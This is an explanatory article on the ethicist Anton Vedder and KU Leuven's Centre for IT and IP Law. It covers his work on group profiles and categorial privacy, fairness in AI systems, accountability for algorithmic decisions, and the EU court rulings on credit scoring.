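# Anton Vedder and technology ethics at KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law

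## Who is Anton Vedder, and why does a law centre do ethics?

Anton Vedder is a philosopher who has spent much of his career among lawyers. He is emeritus professor of technology, law and ethics at KU Leuven in Belgium. He previously did research as an ethicist in the law faculty of Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He writes about how new technology affects older moral and legal ideas such as privacy, fairness and responsibility. One of his early arguments is that privacy should protect people against profiles of the groups they belong to. A later one concerns who must account for decisions that algorithms help to make.

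Vedder worked at the KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP), a research centre in the Faculty of Law and Criminology. IT law covers areas such as data protection, online platforms and cybersecurity, while IP law covers intellectual property such as copyright and patents. CiTiP offers its research partners ethics as well as law, although neither IT law nor IP law obviously requires a philosopher.

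### The centre

Researchportal.be, the Flemish register of research, lists CiTiP alongside the faculty's units for public law, economic law and Roman law. CiTiP dates its beginnings to 1989. LEFIS's *CiTiP 30th anniversary* (2019), a notice for the jubilee conference, pairs that date with Tim Berners-Lee's proposal for what became the World Wide Web. According to the jubilee book, CiTiP's *Rethinking IT and IP Law* (2019), the centre took its present form in 2014, when it succeeded two older Leuven centres, ICRI (the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT) and CIR, which worked on intellectual property. The older centres had some connection to ethics. Joseph Dumortier, the law professor who ran ICRI, also chaired the university's Network Ethics Commission, according to ITAPA's *Joseph Dumortier*, a conference profile.

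In June 2013 ICRI had 24 people by its own count, which leblogdelaneezelblog's *The Interdisciplinary Centre for Law & ICT à Louvain* (2013) copied from the centre's website. CiTiP is now several times that size, though the figure depends on who is counted. KU Leuven's *RU CiTiP* (2025), a job advertisement from May, gives more than 90 researchers. *RU CiTiP – Researcher data/AI law* (2025), a KU Leuven advertisement from November, gives "over 70 researchers and fellows". The lower figure probably doesn't reflect a loss of staff, because it leaves out six professors, nine postdoctoral researchers and two experts who support research and its practical use. Including them brings the total to at least 87, before any teaching assistants.

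Jan De Bruyne, a professor of IT law, has headed the centre since January 2024, according to researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne*. He wrote his doctorate on the liability of certification bodies. Peggy Valcke, a media and technology lawyer, sits on the centre's executive committee. Thomas Margoni, a copyright scholar, is on its board of directors, according to JUS's *Thomas Margoni*.

In researchportal.be's *Research Unit KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)*, CiTiP describes itself as "a law and ethics partner" of large international research projects. Ethics seems to be the newer part of that role. In 2013 ICRI wrote that it sought cross-fertilisation between "legal, technical, economic and socio-cultural perspectives". A later description of CiTiP, AI4Europe's *KU Leuven Centre for IT and IP law*, repeats that sentence with only the word "ethical" added. Vedder's influence could explain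 the change, but so could the European Commission's requests for ethics work in the research it funded over the same years.

### From Utrecht to Leuven

Vedder's doctoral thesis at Utrecht became a book, *The Values of Freedom* (1995). By March 1998 he was at Tilburg Law School, but the talk he gave that month was still ordinary applied ethics. *Some comments on John Harris' Clones, Genes and Human Rights* (1998), presented at a workshop on applied ethics in Rotterdam, was a reply to a British bioethicist.

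From 2000 to 2004 Vedder led a Tilburg project on how globalisation influences the way the law deals with ethical questions. In 2001 he edited the collection *Ethics and the Internet*, which opens with the chapter *The Internet: Moral Benefits, Drawbacks and Innovations* (2001). This was early for a book on internet ethics, three years before Facebook launched.

The year he moved to Leuven is unclear. researchportal.be's *Anton Vedder* lists him as a member of CiTiP from 1 July 2014, but the register gives the same start date for the unit itself. People who joined later have their own dates, so he was probably in Leuven by then, and possibly for some time before. By 2017 he was publishing with younger Leuven colleagues, including Laurens Naudts, his co-author on the accountability of algorithms. His inaugural lecture came out as a short book in 2019. In February 2025 the author notes to a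 Cambridge handbook on AI, Smuha's *Contributors* (2025), listed him as emeritus, but still supervising doctoral projects and sitting on the university's ethics committee for research with possible military use or misuse.

### The law in the background

Much of what CiTiP's researchers do turns on two European laws, and some of their vocabulary is necessary for everything that follows.

EU law defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, as well as a phone's location trace if somebody can work out whose phone it is. Statistics about a group are not personal data if nobody can identify a member from them. This limit is important to Vedder's work on group profiles.

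The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 2018. Anyone who processes personal data needs one of the legal grounds in the regulation, such as consent or a contract, and must follow principles that include keeping the data accurate and using it only for stated purposes.

The data controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and is responsible for that processing under the GDPR. A hospital that rents storage from a cloud company normally remains the controller of its patient records, because it decides what the records are for.

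The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts heavy duties on others, such as screening job applicants. Unlike the GDPR, it can apply to a system that processes no personal data.

### A philosopher under the heading "Law"

Vedder's only listed discipline in the Flemish register is "Law". CiTiP has no separate ethics department, and "Ethics & Law" is a single item in its list of specialities, between eHealth and intellectual property. Ethics is also taught alongside law. The centre's best-known programme is a master's in intellectual property and ICT law, and since 2021 KU Leuven has also run a summer school on the law, ethics and policy of AI. The summer school's academic coordinator, Nathalie Smuha, is a legal scholar and philosopher.

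The mixing of ethics and law is easiest to see in supervision. Two works in the register list a younger researcher, then Vedder, then a Leuven law professor. They are most likely theses supervised by the last two. Naudts's *Fair or Unfair Differentiation?* (2023), on equality and algorithmic decisions, lists the constitutional lawyer Stefan Sottiaux third. Griet Verhenneman's study of patients' privacy and autonomy (2020) lists the health lawyer Herman Nys.

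Other doctoral projects start further from the law. One, titled "Legal responses to the AI-driven work automation: a neo-Aristotelian approach", began in May 2020 with a fellowship from the Research Foundation – Flanders, according to researchportal.be. Neo-Aristotelian ethics starts from Aristotle's question of what makes a human life go well, and judges rules and rights by the answer. Labour law mostly deals with what an employer owes a worker replaced by a machine. An Aristotelian first has to ask what the work contributed to that worker's life, and the answer may differ between a surgeon and someone who sorts parcels. Some people may even be better off without the job, provided they still have an income.

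Erik Kamenjašević's project, which ran from 2019 to 2023, dealt with technology that changes people's moods. In *Ethical and legal considerations of mood enhancement technology*, Kamenjašević first surveys the recurring arguments in the ethical debate. Much of that debate relies on a distinction between therapy, which supports a person's mental health, and enhancement, which lifts mood above the normal level. People often use this distinction to mark some technologies as morally suspect. Kamenjašević, who cites Vedder among those who have discussed the distinction, notes that it depends on an idea of normality that nobody has defined clearly. This matters to lawyers because the law also treats medical products differently from consumer gadgets.

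The most striking of the projects, about judges, began as a doctorate that Giovana Peluso Lopes pursued in Bologna and Leuven. The University of Bologna's *Enhancing decisions in the courtroom* starts from the premise that judges, like everyone else, often decide by intuition, which exposes them to systematic error. The first number they hear pulls their own estimate towards it (anchoring), they neglect base rates, and they judge past conduct with hindsight. According to the abstract, existing procedural rules deal mainly with open bias and do little about the unconscious kind.

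Peluso Lopes's *Enhancing Decisions in the Courtroom* (2025) first looks for ethical grounds for a moral duty of judges to enhance their cognition, then examines how such a duty would fit with existing law on judicial liability. If the book had begun with the law, the question might never have come up, because liability rules cover what happens after a bad decision and offer little on how a judge could become better at deciding. Vedder had published a short piece titled "An obligation to enhance?" in 2019, two years before this project appeared in the register.

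The philosopher of technology Lode Lauwaert holds KU Leuven's chair of Ethics and AI, which is separate from CiTiP. Work from both appears in the handbook that Smuha edited, whose *Frontmatter* lists Naudts and Vedder's chapter on fairness directly before one by Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann on moral responsibility.

### Do ethics and law belong in one centre?

In describing itself, CiTiP cites its track record of combining law and ethics but doesn't argue for the combination. Vedder comes closer to giving an argument. His note in the Cambridge handbook lists his special interest as the "mutual relationships" between technological developments and how people conceive of basic moral and legal notions. If technology can change what such a notion means, someone has to check whether the version in the statutes still works, which is the kind of work philosophers do.

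Accuracy is a good example, and Vedder has supervised a doctoral project on it since 2022. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. This is simple enough for a date of birth, but harder for a credit score that gives someone a 70% chance of repaying a loan. A single repayment or default neither confirms nor refutes that estimate. Lawyers can't resolve this by citing the accuracy principle, because the problem is what "accurate" means for a prediction.

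Ethicists should also draw on law. According to Syndicate's *Ethics at the Edges of Law*, the theologian and lawyer Cathleen Kaveny complains that Christian ethicists treat law as a mere tool for enforcing moral conclusions they have reached elsewhere. In Dorf on Law's *More Things in Heaven and Earth* (2019), a law professor made a milder version of this point after attending a conference of philosophers, arguing that they could do more with the law than they do. Both were writing about American settings, but the complaint applies elsewhere too.

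In 2023, for example, Vedder and Daniela Spajic published an article on a possible moral duty of patients to share their health data, and on the legal barriers to it. Even if patients have such a duty because they benefit from research on other people's records, it doesn't follow that a hospital may take data from a patient who refuses. The law of consent has long dealt with refusals, and an ethicist who ignores it will probably propose a duty that nobody could impose without doing a larger wrong.

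Vedder's inaugural lecture, *Technologische vernieuwing en vernieuwing van ethiek en recht* (2019) ("Technological innovation and the renewal of ethics and law"), is his fullest statement on how the two fields cope with technology. He described three habits that get in the way of settling particular questions well, but declined to settle those questions himself. People look at the technology instead of the practices and routines it changes, those who work in law and ethics are professionally conservative, and European culture inclines towards a negative view of technology. Vedder ascribes the second habit to both professions, which casts doubt on any hope that the centre's ethicists will keep its lawyers open-minded, since the two groups may simply agree with each other.

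The more common worry is that ethics in a law centre shrinks to legal compliance. This could easily happen without anyone intending it. A research consortium with a budget and a deadline wants to know whether it may build its system. Where the GDPR or the AI Act covers the matter, a lawyer can answer, and nobody is then responsible for asking whether anyone should want the system. Some of CiTiP's wording fits this picture. The November 2025 advertisement describes its mission as developing "legal knowledge" in several fields, including ethics. It also requires a law degree, although that proves little for a post in data and AI law. Stronger evidence is that Lidia Dutkiewicz, a doctoral researcher in media law, works as ethics advisor in an EU project. She may be very good at it, but the role evidently doesn't require a philosopher.

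Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, raised nearly the opposite concern at CiTiP's own anniversary conference in 2019. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Three Decades @ the Crossroads of IP, ICT and Law conference*, her keynote attacked the belief that technology "ethics" will fix any problem. She argued that ethics cannot give people legitimate and effective protection against the effects of innovation, and that law has to be at the centre of the discussion. This is an objection to replacing law with ethics, but much less of one to doing ethics in a law centre, where legal colleagues can recognise when a company is offering a voluntary code in place of a binding rule. The Frailest Thing's *In Defense of Technology Ethics, Properly Understood* rejects the choice between ethics and law, arguing that one can resist the capture of ethics by business interests and still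 think that law needs ethical reflection.

Vedder himself does not seem to reduce ethics to compliance. In 2018 he published a short text whose title begins "Why data protection and transparency are not enough". For the jubilee book he wrote *Mind the gap* (2019), on "managing the expectations of legal scholars turning to ethics for help" where the law has no answers yet. Some of his colleagues evidently expected more from ethics than he thought it could deliver.

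But this evidence concerns only one philosopher, Vedder, and he has retired. Naudts, who now works on the political philosophy of AI, has moved to the University of Amsterdam but keeps an affiliation with CiTiP. Smuha works in the same faculty as the centre. Neither holds a post as an ethicist inside the centre, and without such a post the worry about compliance is more serious than it was while Vedder held his chair.

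## When is it unfair to judge people by a group profile?

A group profile ascribes a property to a group of people, such as the residents of a street or the owners of a certain type of car. Companies and governments find such profiles by searching large datasets for patterns, then use them to make decisions about individuals. Vedder objects that many of those individuals don't have the property. Vedder made this argument for Dutch readers in *Het einde van de individualiteit* ("The end of individuality", 1998), followed by an English article, *KDD* (1999). KDD stands for "knowledge discovery in databases", which most people call data mining.

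### Two kinds of profile

Vedder compares a group profile to a sentence. The subject is a group, and the predicate is the property that the profile ascribes to it. His invented examples of such groups include the breadwinners in the Dutch postcode area 3521 JP and the staff of the supermarket on the Kanaalstraat.

A predicate is distributive if it is true of every member of the group. "The supermarket's staff received a loyalty bonus of 250 guilders last year" is distributive if each of them got the money. A predicate is non-distributive if it gives an average, a probability or a comparison between groups. In one of Vedder's examples, the breadwinners of 3521 JP buy more than two bottles of wine a week on average, though some of them may never drink. In another, the supermarket's staff run an increased risk of lung disease.

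Ordinary language often obscures whether a profile is distributive, meaning that it holds for every member of the group. "The breadwinners of 3521 JP earn more than those of 3521 QZ" is distributive only if the worst-paid breadwinner in JP earns more than the best-paid one in QZ. If the sentence compares the total incomes of the two areas, we learn nothing from it about any particular household. Usually someone has to look at the individual members to find out whether a profile holds for all of them.

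The distinction matters because privacy law protects personal data. A distributive profile fits this scheme, since what it says is true of every member of the group, including any member somebody can identify. A non-distributive profile does not fit, because the analyst may start from personal data but makes them anonymous, and the resulting average isn't about anyone in particular. Users of the profile still apply it to individuals as if it were a fact about them.

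Vedder later narrowed this claim in *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems* (2018), accepting that a non-distributive profile also becomes personal data once someone applies it to a demonstrable individual. On this view, a bank that writes "high risk" in a customer's file because of a postcode is processing personal data. The law still does not cover making the profile from anonymous data, or using it in ways that single nobody out, such as never advertising a cheap loan in a certain district. The concession is large because much of the harm that Vedder described in 1998 happens when someone applies the profile to a person.

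### Bad luck in a district of 1,000

Suppose that 120 of the 1,000 residents of a district will develop lung disease, compared with 40 per 1,000 elsewhere, and that a life insurer refuses everyone in the district because of these figures. The profile is correct, but the insurer has refused 880 people who will not develop the disease.

Vedder calls this brute bad luck. People with a poor prognosis who happen to live in a healthy area have the opposite, dumb luck. He feared that the unlucky would far outnumber the lucky, because insurers often individually check the people who pass the first selection. Suppose the healthier districts have 30,000 residents, of whom 1,200 will develop the disease. At first these 1,200 lucky people outnumber the 880 unlucky ones. If a medical examination then identifies 900 of the 1,200, only 300 lucky people remain. The 880 are never examined, so the mistake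 about them is not corrected. A less effective examination could leave the lucky in the majority, so Vedder's prediction depends on the numbers.

An insurer could rightly object that the 880 are not mistakes, because nobody knows in advance who will fall ill, and even an insurer that examined every resident would refuse some people who stay healthy. So the unfairness can't simply be that the insurer refuses people who turn out to be fine. People whose own risk was never high have a stronger complaint. Suppose 300 of the residents used to work in a shipyard, and 100 of the 120 cases will occur among them. The other 700 then have a risk of under 3%, which is lower than elsewhere, but the insurer refuses them because of their neighbours' risk of lung disease.

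People in this position may never find out. Where the law did not require Dutch insurers to accept applicants, as with private life and disability insurance, they could refuse without giving reasons. Data mining makes the real criterion even easier to hide. Vedder suggests that an insurer that found a link between health and car ownership could ask applicants only what type of car they own. Few applicants would suspect that the question was about their health.

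Vedder concluded that privacy was not enough for judging information technology, and that norms of social justice had to join it. One such norm concerns the level of provision that every citizen should be able to reach. Another is equality of opportunity, which counts against excluding people in advance for a property they don't have. He offered three remedies, which one can combine:

- Legislators, or the industry itself, could ban certain uses of group profiles, such as selection by insurers.
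- Society could abandon some grounds of exclusion altogether. Insurers would then stop selecting on health risk by any method.
- A public debate could address the economic changes that make profiling attractive. Dutch health insurers were partly moving to the market and forming alliances with life and disability insurers, which made it tempting to exploit the rich files of the public sickness funds.

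A ban on postcode profiles helps the shipyard workers' 700 neighbours, but an insurer that examines everyone will still turn many of the workers away. Those workers get cover only if insurers stop selecting on health, and then other customers have to pay for it.

Vedder also considered the objection that judging people by group profiles is not new. People have always stereotyped each other, and insurers had long based premiums on burglary and theft figures for regions of three or four provinces without anyone minding. He conceded that every generalisation has this problem to some degree, but he thought the scale had changed. Computers had made profiles easier to produce and more precise, the groups had shrunk from clusters of provinces to single postcode areas, and a trivial criterion could now hide the real one.

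An insurer whose profile was precise enough to tell the shipyard workers from their neighbours would wrong fewer people. But the people it still refused would probably have more trouble finding cover, because any competitor with the same figures would refuse them too.

### Categorial privacy

Vedder calls exclusion from insurance or credit a material consequence. He also expected "immaterial" consequences, which are slower changes in how people regard each other. An abstraction of the group comes to represent the person, who has less and less say in how others see them. Groups may also be stigmatized, for instance if figures about their contacts with the police become common knowledge. In 1999 he called the general tendency "deindividualization", which means judging and treating people by their group's characteristics instead of their own characteristics and merits.

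Vedder proposed a wider notion of privacy to cover these effects, which he called categorial privacy ("categorical" in the 1999 article). It is at stake when someone produces or uses information about a group that is fairly easy to identify, and its members suffer the same disadvantages as they would from information about them as individuals. He wasn't attached to the term. He mainly wanted privacy to cover information extracted from personal data and then applied to individuals as if it were still personal data.

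The usual rights under privacy law, such as inspecting one's data or opting out, offer little protection here. If 50 residents of the invented district withhold their data, the insurer can still estimate the risk from the other 950 and refuse all 1,000.

Vedder therefore wanted profiles to be made and used openly, so that the public could discuss which uses to allow. Epidemiologists might, for example, use technical barriers to keep their health-risk profiles from insurers. If such limits failed, the law could ban making certain profiles at all, much as it might ban making axes as well as hitting people with them. But he thought profiling would be extremely hard to stop, and that society would probably have to put up with many of its non-material effects.

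Later writers took up the problem under other names. Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2023) cites the 1999 article among earlier calls for a new approach to data protection. Some went further than Vedder and looked for a privacy that belongs to the group itself. Helm's *Group Privacy* (2016) traces the traditional notion to a 1978 book by Edward Bloustein, who was concerned with people who choose to associate and confide in each other. The philosopher Luciano Floridi applied group privacy to big data in *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* (2014). He argued that ethics focuses too much on individuals, when those who use data usually target people as members of a group. He also noted that American law already lets groups sue through class actions.

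But a group assembled by an algorithm can hardly hold a right, let alone claim it. Vedder's example from 2018 is people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier, and who turn out to have a high average risk of an incurable disease. They have never met and don't know that they form a group. If rights protect interests, the group would need an interest of its own, and it is hard to find one beyond each owner's interest in fair treatment. If rights give their holder control over what others may do, nobody can exercise that control for the group. A group veto could also do harm, because the residents of the invented district might use it to block research into their lung problems.

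This objection is more serious for Floridi than for Vedder, who wrote in 1998 of the categorial privacy "of individuals". In Vedder's account, the group's members suffer the harm, so they can also hold the right. His definition has a different weakness, because it covers only groups that are relatively easy to identify. The residents of a postcode area qualify, but the owners of Corsas and terriers probably don't. Vedder noted in 2018 that often only the people who defined such a group, or who receive the results directly, can recognise it.

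It is also unclear who could go to court. Nikiforov (2026), in *Closing the EU collective redress gap*, finds that the GDPR ties remedies to identifiable people, and that the AI Act offers only individual complaints even though it repeatedly mentions "groups of persons". In 2018, Vedder proposed a public authority made up of companies, NGOs, ethicists and lawyers, which would identify the rights and interests that data processing affects. For people who don't know that they belong to a group, this is more promising than a group right, because the authority could act without waiting for a claimant.

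### Why a consistent system can still be unfair

In 2025 Vedder returned to the subject with Laurens Naudts in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the common idea that a procedure is unfair if it arbitrarily favours some people over others. They then go through three readings of "arbitrary", taken from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, and argue that an AI system can avoid being arbitrary in each sense and still be unfair.

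Arbitrary can mean unpredictable. A benefits office could explain its algorithm so well that applicants foresee the result, and the algorithm could still put marginalised groups at a disproportionate disadvantage. Arbitrary can also mean unconstrained by existing rules, as when a personnel officer overrides the system to favour an unemployed relative. Software is good at following rules, but those rules can be harmful. Finally, arbitrary can mean irrational, in the sense that nobody has a good reason for treating two people differently. AI most easily avoids this kind of arbitrariness, because it is often used to find differences that seem relevant, and in a large enough dataset almost any attribute will correlate with something.

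These tests all concern procedure. Naudts and Vedder argue that people also judge fairness by a substantive view of what a decision should achieve and whom it may disadvantage. Even impartial rules rest on such a view. For example, whoever wrote the rule for an automated system that gives every speeding driver the same fine decided that a driver's reasons don't count. The system won't spare politicians, which most people would welcome, but it also won't spare someone rushing to hospital to visit a sick relative.

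Naudts and Vedder turn first to the American philosopher John Rawls for a substantive view. Once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, his difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Naudts and Vedder suggest that regulators and designers could choose the option most likely to benefit that group. If the invented district were also the poorest, this would count in favour of spreading the cost of lung disease over all customers. However, Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, not for individual products. Extending them is plausible for an algorithm that allocates welfare benefits, but less so for one insurer's acceptance policy.

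Rawls's theory is distributive, meaning that it judges a society by the shares of goods people receive. (This sense of the word is unrelated to the distributive profiles of 1998.) Relational accounts of fairness also consider how people treat each other and what standing they have. Naudts and Vedder draw here on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that power and opportunity are better understood as social processes than as things to be handed out. Their examples include airport body scanners that recognise only men and women, and so risk treating transgender and non-binary travellers as unrecognisable.

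The Dutch childcare benefits case shows why the difference matters. The authorities used risk scores to assess applications. According to Naudts and Vedder, who rely partly on a 2021 report by Amnesty International, some of the algorithms relied on the prejudiced assumption that ethnic minorities and people living in poverty were more likely to commit fraud. The wider scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents, led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. A distributive account covers the money that families lost. A relational account also covers a parent who got the full benefit, but only after officials had singled out and checked their application, treating them as a suspect for being poor.

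### From bad luck to standing

The chapter keeps much of the 1998 argument. Naudts and Vedder write that some AI systems "deindividualize" people, and they count this as an injustice whatever the outcome. They also imagine a credit-scoring algorithm that links applicants' trustworthiness to their keystrokes as they fill in an online form. Much as in the car question of 1998, a company judges people by a trait that seems irrelevant, and discrimination law offers little help because neither typing nor car ownership is a protected characteristic. Naudts and Vedder suggest that any interference with equal opportunity or equal standing deserves scrutiny, even if its victims belong to no recognised group.

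Categorial privacy, however, no longer appears in the chapter. The explanation of the harm has also changed. In the 1998 account, people ended up in the wrong group largely by chance, whereas the chapter puts far more weight on histories of disadvantage that AI systems reinforce. Naudts's own work moved in the same direction. A 2017 conference paper assessed algorithmic decisions by luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off through bad luck they did not choose. Naudts's 2023 doctoral thesis on unfair differentiation applied Young's ideas about oppression to AI.

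The change is in tension with Vedder's objection in 1998 that profiling stops people from judging others on their own merits. In the chapter, merit is a suspect standard, because somebody has to decide what a "good employee" is and because people have unequal chances to develop their talents. Gender or ethnicity can also be a relevant criterion there, in positive action for disadvantaged groups. Vedder's 1999 definition would count such action as deindividualization, because it treats people by group characteristics. One can defend positive action on relational grounds, since it aims to raise people's standing, but then whether it is wrong to judge people by their group depends on how the judgement affects them.

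### What fairness metrics can and can't settle

Computer scientists have tried to build fairness into systems with metrics, formulas that compare a system's results across individuals or groups. Naudts and Vedder call these efforts laudable but limited. One difficulty is that metrics can conflict. Suppose a bank refuses every loan applicant its system flags as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
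| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and refused | 400 | 100 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 160 | 40 |
| All who would have repaid | 700 | 850 |
| Share of reliable payers refused | 23% | 5% |

In both groups, 60% of the flagged applicants would have defaulted, so a flag is equally reliable and the system is fair by that metric. Yet applicants who would have repaid are almost five times as likely to be refused in group A as in the other group. Naudts and Vedder cite work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases, such as when both groups default at the same rate. So someone has to choose a metric, and Naudts and Vedder worry that the AI Act leaves much of this choice to the companies that provide the systems and to opaque standardisation bodies.

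Most metrics also reflect the distributive view, because they compare how a system divides jobs, loans or errors between groups. They often consider only one protected characteristic at a time, which can hide how the system affects people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial gender classifiers made the most errors with darker-skinned women.

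Defenders of metrics can reasonably reply that someone has to count the outcomes, because each applicant in group A sees only one refusal and could not discover the pattern in the table. A company that adopts a metric also commits itself to a definition of fairness that a regulator can test, whereas nobody has set a threshold for "equal standing". Some scholars whom Naudts and Vedder cite strengthen this defence. Sandra Wachter and colleagues favour metrics that help to undo existing bias over metrics that preserve it. Doaa Abu-Elyounes links types of metric to legal aims, so that the law could indicate which type suits hiring, for instance, and companies would have less freedom to choose.

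This helps a lot with groups that the law already recognises, but less with the applicant who has unusual keystrokes. An auditor could count how many reliable payers the bank refuses because of the way they type, but only after someone has thought of treating them as a group. Even if the number were small, applicants could still object to the bank judging their honesty by their typing.

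## Who must answer for what an information system does?

Much of Vedder's work on responsibility concerns harms to which several organisations contribute and for which each can blame another. For example, a bank might refuse someone a loan because of a low credit score that it bought from a scoring firm and can't explain. The firm could explain the score, at least roughly, but says that it didn't make the decision to refuse the loan. Vedder's work on this problem began with internet providers.

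### When being able to help creates a duty

In *Accountability of Internet Access and Service Providers*, Vedder (2001) asked whether companies that provide internet access must answer for the racist texts, slander and drug offers that others put online. A common defence was that providers can't check everything. Vedder thought this limit was largely a matter of money, and that providers could often find out about harmful material.

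Moral philosophers usually accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Vedder argued that "can" sometimes implies "ought" too. If an organisation can prevent considerable harm with little burden or risk to itself, it ought to do so, and the duty is stronger if nobody else can. Whoever wrote a harmful page is responsible first, but if that person doesn't care, only the provider is left to prevent the harm.

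Who is to blame for harm is a separate question from who had a duty to prevent it, and Vedder sets three conditions for blame. The organisation must have contributed causally to the harm, even if only slightly. It must have acted intentionally, in a weak sense that doesn't require wanting the harm. And a moral norm must have applied to its conduct at the time. How much blame it deserves also depends on whether it was negligent and whether somebody kept it in ignorance. By this standard the bank has a poor excuse, because it chose to buy a score it can't explain.

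Vedder compared this responsibility with strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for damage even when they are not at fault. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson had treated strict liability as a purely legal idea and opposed applying it to online services because it could conflict with freedom of information. Vedder wanted a moral version, concerned less with guilt than with preventing and compensating harm.

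Vedder expected resistance from followers of Kant, for whom blame is a judgement on a responsible person and not a tool for changing behaviour. He replied that everyday blame already takes account of how serious the consequences were, and that most people defend the practice by pointing to its effects, such as deterrence. But a good reason for having a practice of blame doesn't show that a particular company deserves blame.

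The argument also has practical problems. Vedder wrote that recognising harmful material takes little expertise, which is true of racist abuse but not of slander, because a provider can't tell from a web page whether an accusation is false. He also set aside the objection that making providers responsible would threaten free expression and privacy, though he conceded in a footnote that this objection was largely defensible. So the article does more to show what kind of responsibility providers would have than to show that they have it. In a related paper, *Fading Barriers to Potentially Harmful Information*, Vedder was firmer, rejecting both the idea that the internet is a zone of complete freedom and the comparison of providers with transport companies.

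Vedder and Custers (2009), in *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?*, extended the question to everyone who develops, sells or uses a technology. They separated the responsibility to identify a problem from the responsibility to act on it. An engineer may be the first to see that making a device harms the environment, while an NGO is better placed to act. They criticised the popular idea of addressing moral problems mainly at the design stage, since nobody can foresee all the effects that early. They also preferred overlapping responsibilities to gaps in responsibility.

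In the loan case, the scoring firm is best placed to notice that its model gives lower scores to people who have recently moved house, and the bank can decide to lend to them anyway. Neither can use the other's share of the responsibility as an excuse. This is right morally, but it doesn't require anyone to reply to the applicant, and companies that share a duty may each wait for the other to act.

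### What counts as an account

In their 2017 article *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment*, Vedder and Naudts define accountability as the ability to give a forum good reasons that explain and justify a decision. The forum is the person or body entitled to the account. The bank can partly explain its refusal by saying that the score was too low. To justify it, the bank would have to show that the score is a good reason to refuse this applicant. The forum can be hypothetical, so the bank should have its reasons ready even if nobody asks.

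Algorithms make this difficult for technical reasons. Reading the code takes expertise, and even experts may not be able to predict what the program will do with a large dataset. Some algorithms rely on randomisation, which makes their results harder to predict. Others combine several models, as credit scoring often does. Suppose the firm's five models put the applicant's risk of default at 4%, 5%, 6%, 20% and 25%. The average is 12%, and the bank refuses everyone above 10%. Three of the five estimates are below that limit, so no single model explains the refusal.

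A decision can also depend on a chain of earlier ones. If the scoring firm buys a rating of the applicant's address from a data broker, the bank can explain its 10% limit and the firm can explain its averaging, but neither can explain the address rating.

Vedder and Naudts add a second kind of complexity, which comes from the context. An algorithm is used to assess people by past patterns, and its users tend to trust the result as neutral even though somebody chose the algorithm's purpose. It may also sort people into groups that only its makers can recognise, using averages that may not hold for a given member. Trade secrets are part of the context too, and Vedder and Naudts point out that secrecy, unlike the other difficulties, is a decision people make.

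### Where the GDPR's tools fall short

Vedder and Naudts wrote after the EU had adopted the GDPR but before it applied. They examined several of its tools, starting with those that require data controllers to check themselves. Controllers must keep records of their processing and, if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, assess its impact beforehand. Vedder and Naudts saw impact assessments as a useful first step but also wanted review after the fact, because a company carries out the assessment before it knows all the effects and may struggle to identify unfair treatment in advance when a system's purpose is to treat people differently.

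Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", a bank might escape the rule by having an employee look at the score before refusing an applicant. The rule also has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by legislation, and explicit consent. Where a bank relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Vedder and Naudts doubted that this would help much. An employee may hesitate to overrule a figure that looks mathematical, applicants can hardly contest reasons they don't understand, and few people have time to check every automated decision about them.

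The remaining tool is transparency. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but in 2017 it was unclear whether this meant the mathematics or an argument in words. A bank could disclose its purpose and the types of data it used without revealing which factor counted most.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since ruled on a case much like that of the bank and the scoring firm. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

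The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap. The agency would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could give none because it generally doesn't have the information. The ruling solves a large part of the problem of chained decisions from 2017, because a bank employee's signature on the refusal no longer exempts the agency from Article 22.

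The rule is less clear when a lender treats the score as one consideration among several. The Court set no percentage. A score that leads to refusal in 95% of cases is surely covered, but one that does so in 60% may not be. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the answer depends mainly on how lenders behave. An agency's duties therefore depend on something it doesn't control and may not know about.

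In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an operator refused a customer a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Vedder and Naudts had warned that a credit score could affect people's other opportunities in life, and this refusal is a modest example. The scoring firm told the customer that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good, even though the operator had refused her.

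The CJEU ruled that the "logic involved" meant the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied, and that she had a right to an explanation of them. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, even if the system is complex, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the applicant would have passed after two more years at the same address.

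The ruling also requires a firm that claims trade secrecy to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Member states cannot make a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets, as Austria had done.

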